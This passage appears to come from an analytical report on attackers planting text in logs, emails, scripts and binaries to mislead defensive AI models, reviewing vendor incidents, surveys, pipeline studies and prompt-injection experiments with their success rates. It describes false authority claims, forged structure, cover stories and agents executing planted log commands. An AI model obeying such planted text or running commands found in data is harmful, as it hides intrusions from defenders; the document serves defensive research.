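It is less clear how well the techniques worked. The agents reported mostly failures at first and almost universal success later, but Sophos found that the lab's own test output didn't necessarily support the later figures. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that he can't fully explain the difference, but that hallucination, a language model's tendency to state false things as fact, probably played a part. This explanation is plausible because the agents were reporting on their own work, though Sophos has an interest in doubting claims that attackers can bypass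 its product.

If the agents did exaggerate, labs like this could lead operators to try a technique more often without making it more effective. Operators decide whether to use a technique based on how often they believe it works, so a lab that tested planted text and overstated the results would lead to more attempts.

The two cases are a poor guide to how many intruders run such labs. The vendors found both because the intruder had connected a test machine to a customer's account. Intruders who didn't connect their labs to customers' accounts would be much harder to notice.

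### How an attack carries over from a copy

Testing on a copy is useful only if the results hold for the real system. The best measurement of this for a working security product comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which reports attacks on Gmail's malware scanning, carried out with Google's permission. The target was Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types. Magika isn't a language model, so the attacks' exact success rates don't apply to planted text, but the experiments separate the different things an attacker might know.

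Gmail uses Magika to route attachments to scanners. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs and may find nothing. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers calculated which of these bytes affected Magika's output most and changed a few that the file didn't need in order to work.

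In the first experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, because Google had published Magika's code and parameters and Gmail used the same version. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files while keeping them usable. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. To do this, they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed and remove its .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. A victim might have had trouble opening the resulting file.

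The researchers then withheld the target model's parameters from the attacker, who still knew Magika's design and could train substitute models on similar data.

| What the defender kept secret | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The exact model | 90% success with 13 bytes changed |
| The trained parameters | One substitute model | 35% with 10 bytes changed |
| Which parts of the file the model reads | Up to 4,096 substitutes | Above 90% |
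| A key that scrambles the input | 512 substitutes | 20% with 50 bytes changed |

The number of changed bytes varies between rows, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is clear. Retraining the model made the attack much less reliable, but an attacker could recover most of the lost reliability by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Hiding which bytes the model read helped for the same reason, but an attacker could get around it in the same way. An attacker could also narrow down which bytes the model read by sending probe files and watching how the system classified them.

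The scrambling key held up better because there were too many possible keys to imitate. Google put this defence into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say that none of their attacks still work there, though they don't claim that it stops every attack. Attackers who can query the real system do better than those who rely on substitutes.

A defender's prompt resembles the hidden choice of bytes more than the key. An intruder can't see it, but there are only so many sensible ways to ask a model whether an alert is malicious. He could write 50 such prompts, test his text against them, and keep the version that works on most. This is an inference from a different kind of model, and plain sentences may carry over better or worse than altered bytes. Nobody has published an equivalent study of a defensive language model in production that would settle this.

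The study also gives a reason to doubt that intruders will attack a model just because they can. Researchers have known about attacks of this type for more than ten years, yet Nasr and colleagues say there are very few cases of real attackers using them to cause harm. The usual explanation is that attackers have an easier method that works.

### What a copy of the model leaves out

Many products may run on the same few models, as in the monoculture argument, and an intruder can often get the same model through an ordinary account. But the defender's system also includes a prompt, tools, a way of selecting data and a particular model version. An intruder who plants text during a real intrusion may never find out what effect it had.

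The unknown prompt is probably not the intruder's largest problem, for the reason just given. The model version matters more the longer he waits between the test and the attack, because the supplier can replace the model in that time. The extortionist who tested on an old version of Cortex XDR took this risk with ordinary software. If agents can repeat a round of tests in days, the intruder can reduce the risk by checking his text again shortly before he uses it.

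The defender's tools are harder to imitate. Suppose an intruder plants a note saying that a script is part of a scheduled backup. A model that sees only the note and the script might accept this, while one that can look up the company's backup schedule could find that no such job exists. The intruder could build the same lookup tool, but he couldn't reproduce its results unless he had already stolen the company's records.

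Data selection is likely to matter most, because it determines whether an intruder's text reaches the model at all, and intruders can't learn about it by practicing on a copy of the model. They don't know which fields a given product passes to its model, and for many products other outsiders don't either.

Testing can help an intruder choose the best text, but it doesn't change how often the model reads the field containing that text. For example, an intruder might have ten candidate texts, one of which would change the real model's verdict 35% of the time, while the other nine would each do so 5% of the time. If he picks at random, his average chance is 8%. A perfect test would raise it to 35%. Testing on an imperfect copy that picks out the best text half the time, and one of the others otherwise, would raise it to 20%. If the model reads the field only half the time, these chances fall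 to 4%, 17.5% and 10%.

The other large gap is the lack of feedback, which varies a lot between targets. Someone testing an email filter can open an account with the same mail provider and see whether his message arrives, as the researchers did with Gmail. EDR often blocks a program within seconds, so the intruder quickly learns that it was detected. He gets no such feedback from a model that sorts alerts. If nobody responds to his intrusion, his note may have misled the model, the model may never have received the note, or an analyst may be quietly watching him.

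Suppose that 90% of comparable intrusions draw no visible response in the first week, and that an effective note would raise this to 93%. An intruder would learn almost nothing from a quiet week, because it is only 1.03 times as likely with an effective note as without one. He would need hundreds of intrusions to detect the difference, and few crews could keep everything else constant for that long. An intruder can therefore improve a text against a file scanner or email filter much as he improves malware, but against a SOC's triage model he relies mostly on tests with his own copy.

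### What intruders' own records show

Direct evidence that intruders test against defensive language models would look like the records from the lab Sophos described, with a model's verdict in place of the EDR result. Such tests should be easy for the lab's operator to run. The operator already had agents, a scoring loop and accounts with a model supplier, and prompting a model to classify a file is simpler than setting up a Windows machine with a commercial EDR agent. Yet Sophos's account describes tests against endpoint products only.

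Cisco Talos collected many prompt logs that intruders had left on computers and published about ten cases from them, including crimes without a ransom demand, such as bulk mailing, cryptocurrency mining, credential theft and fraud. None of the published cases shows anyone testing text against a defender's language model. The closest is a Chinese-speaking operator who attacked an AI service to use its models without paying.

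Ten cases are too few to rule out much. If 10% of such operators tested against defensive models, a random sample of ten would still include none of them 35% of the time. The sample also isn't random, and several of these operators had little reason to expect a defensive model. But Cisco Talos would probably have reported such a test if it had found one, so the lack of any such report is some evidence that the practice was rare in the larger collection.

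The logs do show intruders misleading the AI assistants they used for attacks. Most of the operators got help by claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a security competition. One group wrote its agents' instructions in neutral verbs, so that no single request looked like part of an attack. A false claim of authorisation is also an obvious thing to plant in a log or script for a defensive model to read. These operators have already practised the wording, though they did so with assistants whose replies they could see, which let them try again. They couldn't do that with a model inside somebody else's SOC.

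The older leaks have little bearing on the question. Conti's chats became public in early 2022, before security vendors had begun selling assistants built on modern language models, so the group had almost none to test against. The chats do show how a crew responds when a product blocks its attacks. Jones reports that Conti wanted a Sophos licence partly because Sophos's software was stopping its malware. If crews treat language models the same way, they will start testing them seriously when the models begin to stop their intrusions.

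## Surveys and pipeline studies: how many models there are and what they read

Estimates of the adoption of defensive models range from 1% to 79%, so it is hard to say how often intruders encounter them. The estimates cover different things, from a chatbot open in an analyst's browser to an agent that investigates alerts by itself.

### What the adoption surveys count

The highest figure, 79%, comes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation that has surveyed SOC staff for ten years. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports the answers of 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 36% said AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% said they used such tools outside the defined workflow. The rest either prohibited the tools or didn't know.

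Planted text reaches models in different ways in the 36% and the 43%. In a defined workflow, a model may read every alert of a certain type. Outside one, the text reaches a model only if a log entry catches an analyst's attention and the analyst pastes it into a chatbot.

The question also covers much more than language models. Software that learns a user's normal login times is machine learning, but instructions written in a log cannot manipulate it. Crowley found that 20% of respondents build their own tools with general machine-learning frameworks, and some of these tools may contain no language model. The 36% is therefore closer to an upper limit for language models in SOC workflows than to an estimate. It is also a share of respondents rather than of SOCs. SANS (2026) presents the 79% on its website as a share of SOCs, although several respondents may work for the same one.

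Security vendors' surveys address the question more directly, but vendors have products to sell. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI is part of 77% of security stacks, but warns that some respondents may have misidentified the type of AI they use. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had no plans to use it. The 4% looks low beside the 21% in Crowley's survey who banned the tools or didn't know about them. Prophet Security sells AI to SOCs, and its respondents were probably keener on AI than most.

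The lowest figure covers only AI SOC agents, products that investigate alerts on their own. According to Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached*, the research firm Gartner put their adoption at 1% to 5% of the market in 2025. Vendors' adoption figures, according to the same article, often include customers who only switched a feature on or said in a survey that they were considering it.

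The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 10% of SOCs say AI has delivered excellent value, which is a measure of satisfaction rather than adoption. About 19% reported good value, and the other 71% reported some value or none. The figures come from the 2026 Maturity Report of SOC-CMM, a project that publishes a model for assessing SOCs. It surveyed roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March. The article is a contributed piece that promotes the AI platform of a vendor, Conifers. It attributes the poor results to disconnected tools, which is the problem Conifers says its platform solves.

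A disappointing model can read the same logs as a good one, so the 10% figure doesn't affect how many SOCs an intruder's text could reach. It may affect how much an intruder gains by misleading the model, since analysts probably give less attention to a tool they find useless.

*SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (SOC-CMM, 2026) has more relevant figures on growth. Compared with the year before, use of off-the-shelf language models rose by 55%, AI agents by 118% and AI co-pilots by 145%. SOC-CMM cautions that these results are still relatively short-term. The growth rates also don't show how common the tools are, since a rise of 118% could be from 2% to 4.4% or from 20% to 43.6%. If Gartner and SOC-CMM were counting the same products, a 118% rise applied to Gartner's range would put AI SOC agents at about 2% to 11% in 2026.

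About 65% of the SOCs in SOC-CMM's survey use AI without customising it, and 38% of respondents to Crowley's survey said they do the same. The monoculture argument applies best to products used this way, because a text that works against a product's default settings could work against many of its customers.

A reasonable guess from all this is that language models routinely read alerts or logs in between a few per cent and a third of SOCs in 2026. The 30% used earlier to illustrate the gain formula is near the top of that range. Email filters and file scanners would add more models, including at small businesses that have no SOC and so appear in none of these surveys.

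### How much authority the models hold

An intruder gains less by targeting a model that writes summaries for an analyst than one that closes alerts. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied how practitioners use language models by analysing 892 Reddit posts written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use, 139 concerned triage and incident response. Writing scripts and search queries came up in 88, and drafting reports in 84. Some of these uses don't expose the model to an intruder's text, because a model that only writes a search query doesn't read the results.

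Analysts mostly described using the model as an assistant in investigations and checking its ideas. Some teams let it make a first assessment, which a person then approved or rejected. Only five posts described pipelines that act with little human involvement. One came from a security chief whose system isolates computers and disables suspicious accounts.

Five posts are 1.5% of those that described a use, but this share probably understates how often models have the authority that matters to intruders, who usually want the defender to do nothing. One practitioner's team has models assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to a person. Another practitioner credits agents with reducing half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three alerts a day. These models take no action on any computer, but people never look at most of the alerts they dismiss.

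The study's researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more engaged with new technology than other practitioners. The posts end in September 2025, before some of the growth that SOC-CMM measured. In an April preprint of the same study, Nath and colleagues add that 373 of the posts discussed adoption, and that active users leaned towards lower-risk tasks whose results they could easily check.

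Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI reached a similar conclusion in a report that Help Net Security covered in May 2026. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews with people who run AI tools in SOCs, and public comments. They describe a common pattern, "pilot purgatory", in which a successful trial leads to a small deployment that never expands into higher-stakes work. In these deployments, the model adds context to alerts and writes summaries, while analysts still make the decisions. Some of the comments came from Reddit, so the report's evidence isn't entirely independent of the Reddit study.

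One of their case studies is an exception. Within weeks, an AI-driven service at a large European company automated the jobs of staff who triaged phishing emails and analysed message headers. The sender of a phishing email writes nearly everything such a service reads.

Models can also influence decisions they have no authority to make. Merlin Gillespie, chief technology officer of the security company Cybanetix, told Help Net Security that he had seen an AI-generated conclusion unsettle teams even when the data suggested a more benign explanation. A false all-clear might sway analysts in the same way. But Rochford points out that analysts may see AI summaries on every alert without trusting them. In most SOCs, planted text would probably have to mislead a person as well as a model.

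### From a web request to a prompt

Suppose the company in the opening example has a model that reads alerts. The intruder's note still has to get from the user agent field of a web request into the model's prompt, and he can see almost none of the steps in between.

The web server has to record the user agent field, which some standard log formats include and others leave out. Cloud logs can record more of what an intruder writes. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), who built an agent that investigates activity around decoy storage in Amazon's cloud, point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that cloud providers record user agent strings and the names of stored objects verbatim. Text from a blocked request can also end up in a log. SC Media reports an attack, demonstrated at the DEF CON 34 security conference, in which a web firewall blocked a request but logged its user agent, and an AI agent then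 read the entry when a user asked it to review errors. An outsider can often tell which cloud or server software a site uses, and a block page shows that something inspected the request, but neither reveals what the log contains.

The organisation then has to collect and keep the entry. Storing logs costs money, so organisations often collect only some sources, keep a sample, or delete old entries. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence such choices can remove. They reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports and generated matching logs. For ten of the intrusions, they calculated what share of the attackers' actions the remaining logs could prove.

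| Logs available | Attack actions the logs could prove |
|---|---|
| All sources | 97.3% |
| A sample of related records | 94.7% |
| Endpoint logs only | 85.3% |
| Each source for a limited time | 65.3% |
| Network logs only | 37.3% |

A note in a web server's log might disappear entirely if the company collected only endpoint logs, even if other evidence survived. Such gaps seem to be common. *State of Security 2025* (Splunk, 2025), a survey of 2,058 security leaders in nine countries, reports that 57% lost investigation time to gaps in their data management. The intruder can't see any of these settings from outside.

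Next, the SIEM parses the entry, splitting the line into named fields. One parser may keep the original user agent string, while another converts it into a browser name and version and files the intruder's note under "unknown". Vendors often document their standard parsers, so an intruder who knows which SIEM the company uses could look up how it treats the field, but he wouldn't know whether the company had changed the settings.

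Length limits can cut the text at any of these stages, and a note that is cut short may lose its main message. Outsiders can detect the web server's limit because the server rejects longer headers, but they can't see later limits. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend that defenders limit the length of every value the client supplies, escape special characters, and mark the text as data before it enters a prompt, though their own prototype does none of this yet.

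Most log entries stop at this stage because no rule turns them into alerts. The intruder's note is more likely than most to trigger one because it arrives with an SQL injection attempt, which many rules are designed to detect. Even so, the alert may contain only the rule's name, the time and the sender's address, leaving the user agent in the log. Fuchs (2026) also says in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, although a model that reads every alert would change that.

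A model that reads only alerts will mostly read an intruder's note after an alert rule has caught him, which is when he has most to gain from it.

A model that receives an alert may search for related entries. Manivannan and Alharthi's system groups events into sessions by identity, credential, source address and resource, using only values that the cloud provider derives. The user agent string therefore doesn't affect which session an entry joins, but the model may still read the string as part of that session. A model that searches more freely could find the note through an unrelated query or miss it altogether. Search tools may also return short previews first, which could omit the note.

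Finally, the product assembles the prompt from fields its developers chose, and vendors rarely publish the list. Some products may have another model summarise the raw entry first, in which case the final model never receives the intruder's exact words.

Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the seven stages (recording, collection, parsing, length limits, alerting, retrieval and prompt assembly) keeps the text 90% of the time, it reaches the prompt 48% of the time, and if each keeps it 70% of the time, 8%. These percentages are invented, and the real losses aren't random. A parser that discards the user agent does so for every request, so an intruder gains nothing by sending the note a thousand times. Repetition helps only against something like sampling, where each entry has its own chance of being kept.

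Demonstrations can make it look easier than it is for an intruder's text to reach a model. LevelBlue describes proofs of concept in which an AI agent reads log files from a database and summarises them, as a SOC's model might. This is a fair test of what a model does with text in a log, but it leaves out most of the stages at which a real SOC could lose the text.

### A test in a production SIEM

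*Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster by John Seymour of Salesforce, comes closest to measuring the whole path from attacker-controlled text to an agent's behavior. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text injected into each field reached the agents built on top of the SIEM and steered them.

The abstract gives no numbers, so we can't get a value for *r* from it, but it suggests that the results varied. Seymour says he reports which fields reliably carry text to an agent, which agents can be steered, and which effects are realistic rather than theoretical. He would have little reason to draw these distinctions if every field had worked against every agent.

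Even full results would describe only one enterprise's pipeline. Another company's parser might drop a field that this pipeline keeps, and a product update could change which fields are kept. The findings should carry over best between companies that run the same SIEM and agent with default settings.

Any defender could run a simpler version of the test by putting a harmless, unique string in each field and looking for it in the prompts that the model receives. This would remove much of the defender's uncertainty about which fields the model reads, without misleading the model. Intruders usually can't see the prompts, so they mostly have to guess.

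### How much of the log an agent finds

Even if a field survives ingestion, the agent may never look at the entry that contains it. Wang and colleagues measured what could be proved from the logs and tested how much of that evidence agents found. APTInvestBench contains 370 cases, each combining one of the reconstructed intrusions with one of seven logging conditions. The agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the intrusion, and searches the logs with read-only tools. An intruder's action counts as found if the search results contain enough records to prove it.

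In tests of eleven models on cases from ten intrusions, agents found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could prove, but their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0%. This suggests that agents leave much of the relevant log unread even when they investigate the right organisation at the right time.

But 44.3% isn't an estimate of *r*, because 70.1% of provable actions needed at least two records when all logs were available, so an agent could read the intruder's line and still miss another record it needed. If an action needs two records and the agent finds each independently, a success rate of 44.3% means that it finds each one about 67% of the time. An intruder can also put his text in the request most likely to raise an alert, where the agent may then start. So a well-placed note would probably reach the model more than 44.3% of the time.

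On the other hand, the benchmark counts a record as found when a search returns its identifier, even if the agent saw only a preview. The logs are also synthetic, and the benchmark doesn't track individual fields such as the user agent. The 25.0% figure is even less relevant, because text can influence a model that never cites it.

The differences between models may matter more than the average. With all logs available, fixed searches on the supplied leads proved 16.4% of the provable actions, compared with 59.0% for MiniMax-M3 and 80.3% for GPT-6 Astra. A more thorough agent reads more of what intruders wrote, so *r* could rise as SOCs adopt stronger models. Those models would then have to resist planted text better to keep the overall risk the same.

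Which records an agent finds is also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues compared runs with all logs against runs with just endpoint logs, counting only actions whose relevant evidence was identical in both. MiniMax-M3 found sufficient evidence for 62.5% of these actions with all logs and 40.6% with endpoint logs only, whereas all five GPT models found sufficient evidence for more actions without the other logs. An intruder who knew which logs a company kept couldn't tell from that alone which lines the company's agent would read.

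### Why files and emails are easier

File scanners and email filters have far fewer stages at which planted text can get lost. These products examine the object the intruder sent, so whether his text reaches the model doesn't depend on a log format or a later search. A phishing email's visible text also has to arrive intact, because the sender wants the recipient to read it.

An intruder's text may still not reach a model. An email service may reject a message because of the sender's address, and a scanner may skip large files or extract only certain parts. Google's file-type model Magika is an extreme case because it reads only a small part of each file. Running a language model on every message costs money, so a vendor might reserve it for messages that cheaper checks can't classify. The model would then read a smaller share of emails, but those would be the emails for which its verdict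 matters most.

Emails can also reach a model when employees report them as suspicious. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their SOC. A triage model may receive the entire reported email, even if the company's email filter contains no model.

The 50% used for *r* in the earlier examples is therefore probably too low for text in a file that a model-based scanner accepts, and too high for text in a log field that an intruder chose without knowing the pipeline. An intruder who wants to be fairly sure that a model reads his text has good reason to put it in a file or an email.

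## Controlled experiments: what happens when a model reads planted text

In published experiments, text planted for a model has worked anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. This spread comes from differences in the kind of text, the model, and the question the model has to answer, and the intruder chooses only the kind of text.

Four kinds of planted text come up repeatedly. In a direct override, the intruder tells the model to disregard its instructions. In a false authority claim, the intruder poses as someone the model should defer to, such as a security administrator. In forged structure, the intruder imitates the formatting around the data so that the model mistakes the planted text for part of the system. In a cover story, the intruder describes the activity as harmless without giving the model any orders.

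### Labels, summaries and recommendations

Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of planted text in logs: direct overrides, false authority, forged structure and instructions that imitated encoded data. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added planted text to one randomly chosen field of every malicious entry. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Testing each kind of text on all three tasks at four levels of defence made 48 conditions.

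The lowest level of defence gave the model the raw fields and a bare description of its role. The second added tags to separate the fields and a warning in the prompt that their contents were untrusted. The other two levels kept the tags and added either a filter for suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers.

| Defence | False authority: malicious entries labelled benign | Forged structure: summaries affected | Forged structure: advice to take no action | Average over all texts and tasks |
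|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags and a phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 10% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never led gpt-4o-mini to label a malicious entry benign, at any level of defence. The 68% is therefore probably due to the false authority claim and not to attacks the model would have missed anyway. Pandey and Bhujang report no run without planted text, though, so the override may have made the model flag entries it would otherwise have missed.

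The averages in the last column include two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, so they understate how often an intruder who chose well would succeed. An intruder who used the best text for each task would succeed 68% of the time on average without defences, and 30% with fixed answers.

More protection didn't always help. False authority claims worked 15% of the time with tags and a warning alone, but 33% of the time when the model was also limited to fixed answers. This 18-point gap is larger than the error margin of 7 to 9 points on each figure. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the claim influences the model before the limit on its answers applies, but they didn't test this.

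The log entries came from templates, without the cut-off fields and conversion errors of real logs, and gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program based on earlier research, which predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of undefended entries, but the actual figure was zero. The rates they measured may be just as poor a guide to the models that SOCs use now.

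### How the analyst asks

The same model can respond differently to the same planted text depending on how the analyst phrases the request. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Nakajima tested an agent for forensic investigations. The agent used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from computers, to examine a Windows machine that an attacker already controlled. The attacker had planted text in a scheduled task, using forged structure and false authority to try to make the agent report no threat.

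Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four prompts, 800 in total. The first prompt set out the steps and specified an exact data format for the answer. The others were progressively more casual.

| Prompt | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
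| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

On average, the planted text succeeded 3% of the time with the strict prompt and 76% with the brief review. Automated pipelines usually need a strict format because another program has to read the answer, so this kind of text may work less often on them than on a chatbot that an analyst asks for a quick opinion.

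The strict format isn't a dependable defence, given Pandey and Bhujang's results when they fixed the permitted answers. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because Nakajima's strict prompt also told the model how to proceed and asked it for reasons. The format, the instructions or the request for reasons could have made the difference. Nakajima also demonstrated text that cast suspicion on a legitimate task and text that made the agent run commands, but he took measurements only for text that hid evidence.

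A study of log summaries produced similarly varied results. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs with five small open models, which had to summarise suspicious activity in web logs. The planted text was in the user agent field, as in the opening example.

| Logs available | One planted entry | One entry disguised as a security event | Repeated entries |
|---|---|---|---|
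| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

The overall success rate of 16.1% is the average of these nine figures, so a different choice of batch sizes would have changed it. Two of the four zeros occurred because the search step never gave the model the planted entry. In the other two, the model read the entry and didn't follow it.

The study's methods support only modest conclusions. In the conditions where Emerging Evaluations Project describes retrieval, the entry reached the model either every time or never, which suggests that the runs reused the same logs. If so, the 50 runs per model show how consistently each model reacts to one set of logs but provide little evidence of how it would react to others.

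A run counted as a success if the summary passed on the attacker's email address, whether or not it hid the intrusion. In one quoted success, Mistral 7B reported a critical anomaly and told the reader to contact the attacker about it. That could help an attacker deceive the analyst, but an intruder who hoped to go unnoticed would have failed. The 60.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often planted text hides an attack.

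### Comments in malicious scripts

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes an experiment that began with a real attempt to mislead AI reviewers. In March 2026, the company's threat researchers were investigating abuse of Workers, small programs that customers run on Cloudflare's network. One script, used to tunnel internet traffic, contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless.

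In a first test on short excerpts, such notices seemed mostly to make models more suspicious. The researchers then ran a larger test on 100 scripts that Cloudflare's production rules had blocked as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between one and 1,000 comments at random points and made 18,400 calls to seven models, which they did not name. Three were flagship "frontier" models, and four were faster and cheaper.

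The models flagged 67.3% of scripts without added comments, 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and between 98% and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can make a model more likely to judge a script benign, while many reveal the author's intent.

File size may explain much of this pattern. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with sparse comments must contain most of the large files. Before any comments were added, models caught 94% of scripts under 100 KB but only 17.6% of those over 3 MB. The average for all scripts of 100 KB or more, calculated from Cloudflare's figures, is about 51%. Models could therefore catch 53.3% of a group made up of such files even if the comments had no effect. Likewise, the group with dense comments probably consists mostly of small scripts,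 which the models would nearly always have caught anyway.

Comparing the same scripts with and without comments avoids this problem.

| Model (names withheld) | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
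| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average of the seven | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Twenty comments lowered detection for two models, raised it for four and left one unchanged. An intruder who didn't know which of the seven he faced would have gained almost nothing on average. With 1,000 comments, his chance of getting caught would have risen by about seven percentage points. The original script contained thousands of lines of notices, which probably made it more likely to be detected.

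The one large success also looks less impressive to an intruder, who needs his script to go undetected. Comments cut the first non-frontier model's detection rate by 23 points, to 67%, but that was still at least as high as any frontier model's rate with the same comments. On these figures, the intruder would have done slightly better against a frontier model without using comments.

Large files helped the intruder much more than comments did. Detection was 76 points lower for scripts over 3 MB than for those under 100 KB, while adding 20 comments to the large scripts lowered it by only about five more points. Cloudflare didn't test enlarged versions of the small scripts, so the large ones may have been harder to judge for other reasons. But its explanation, that harmless library code crowds out the malicious part, is plausible. Adding such code is an ordinary form of obfuscation that leaves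 no planted sentence for a defender to search for, and an intruder can do it without knowing how the model responds to persuasion.

Defenders can also delete a script's comments before a model reads it, as Cloudflare recommends. This removes the planted text with almost no downside. Deletion works less well for logs or compiled programs, where the field containing the text may also be evidence.

### Cover stories and newer models

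Recent models nearly always ignore direct overrides, but plausible lies still mislead some of them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave models the kind of evidence that a scanner extracts from a compiled program, such as its text strings and the system functions it uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs. A direct override changed none of those 35 verdicts to benign, but a cover story that presented the program as legitimate security software, without changing its behaviour, changed 30.

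GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 read the same cover story and called none of the 35 samples benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a milder label than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 15 a milder label, usually "suspicious" in both cases. This could delay the investigation in a busy SOC. However, Choi and colleagues selected the 35 samples based on Gemini's verdicts, and they counted every milder verdict from the other two models as a success, even if the model would have given it without the cover story. They also report nine samples that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious both with and without the text, so the story's effect was probably smaller than these counts suggest.

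The story in the planted text has to fit the program. Gemini called 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs benign when they carried an adapted version of the text. Many of the 40 resembled software for hijacking internet-connected devices. GPT-5.5 Pro gave a milder verdict on one and Claude Opus 4.7 on three. On the Windows set, a warning in the prompt cut Gemini's benign verdicts from 29 to 15 of 35, so the text still worked 43% of the time.

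Choi and colleagues settled on the text before the test and didn't adapt it to each file. An intruder could therefore reuse one text, which is less work than tailoring a text to each file. But writing it took more than one attempt, because some models recognised an earlier version as an excuse aimed at analysts and the researchers changed it.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested newer Gemini models on alerts from a simulated corporate network. Fixed instructions planted in the logs led Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one attack it would otherwise have kept open, but had no such effect on Gemini 4. Canale then had another model play the attacker, writing text for each case and trying again after seeing only the verdict.

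Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. With planted text, the attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 attacks without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt, but none of the rest in three more attempts. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as false claims that somebody had authorised the activity.

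The gap between models is even wider for agents that can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on fixing faults in cloud services, which involves reading logs in much the same way as finding intruders does. Shah planted commands in the logs and told the models they could investigate and fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the models only to investigate, the rate fell to 30% for Llama and was 2% or less for every other model.

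Shah also ran the agents on logs with no attack, and Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of those trials. Some of its failures therefore come from treating any command in a log as something to run. A newer or larger model isn't always safer. In Shah's tests, Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company as Sonnet 4.6, ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials.

Together these results suggest that planted text succeeds less often against better models, though mainly when the text is crude. The experiments didn't include the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which found the most evidence in the APTInvestBench tests. SOCs may also prefer cheaper models for routine alerts. In one of Canale's simulated runs, triage cost $1.99 with Gemini 4 and $0.20 with flash-lite, so a SOC with many alerts has a reason to choose flash-lite even though it is easier to mislead.

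### How often models notice the text

Cloudflare's tests with 1,000 comments are the clearest measurement of backfire. Detection of the same scripts rose for five of seven models, by as much as 26 points. One model flagged 68% of scripts when the 1,000 comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian.

The test contained only malicious scripts, so it can't show how often a model would flag harmless code with similar notices. A model that flags every file with a note to AI reviewers might also block code from honest developers who leave instructions for their coding assistants.

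Shah counted how often agents pointed out the planted text. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 80% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, while GPT-4o did so in 9% and Llama in none. The models that were hardest to mislead were also the most likely to point it out. They still weren't entirely safe, since Sonnet ran a dangerous command in 19% of trials, though never the planted one.

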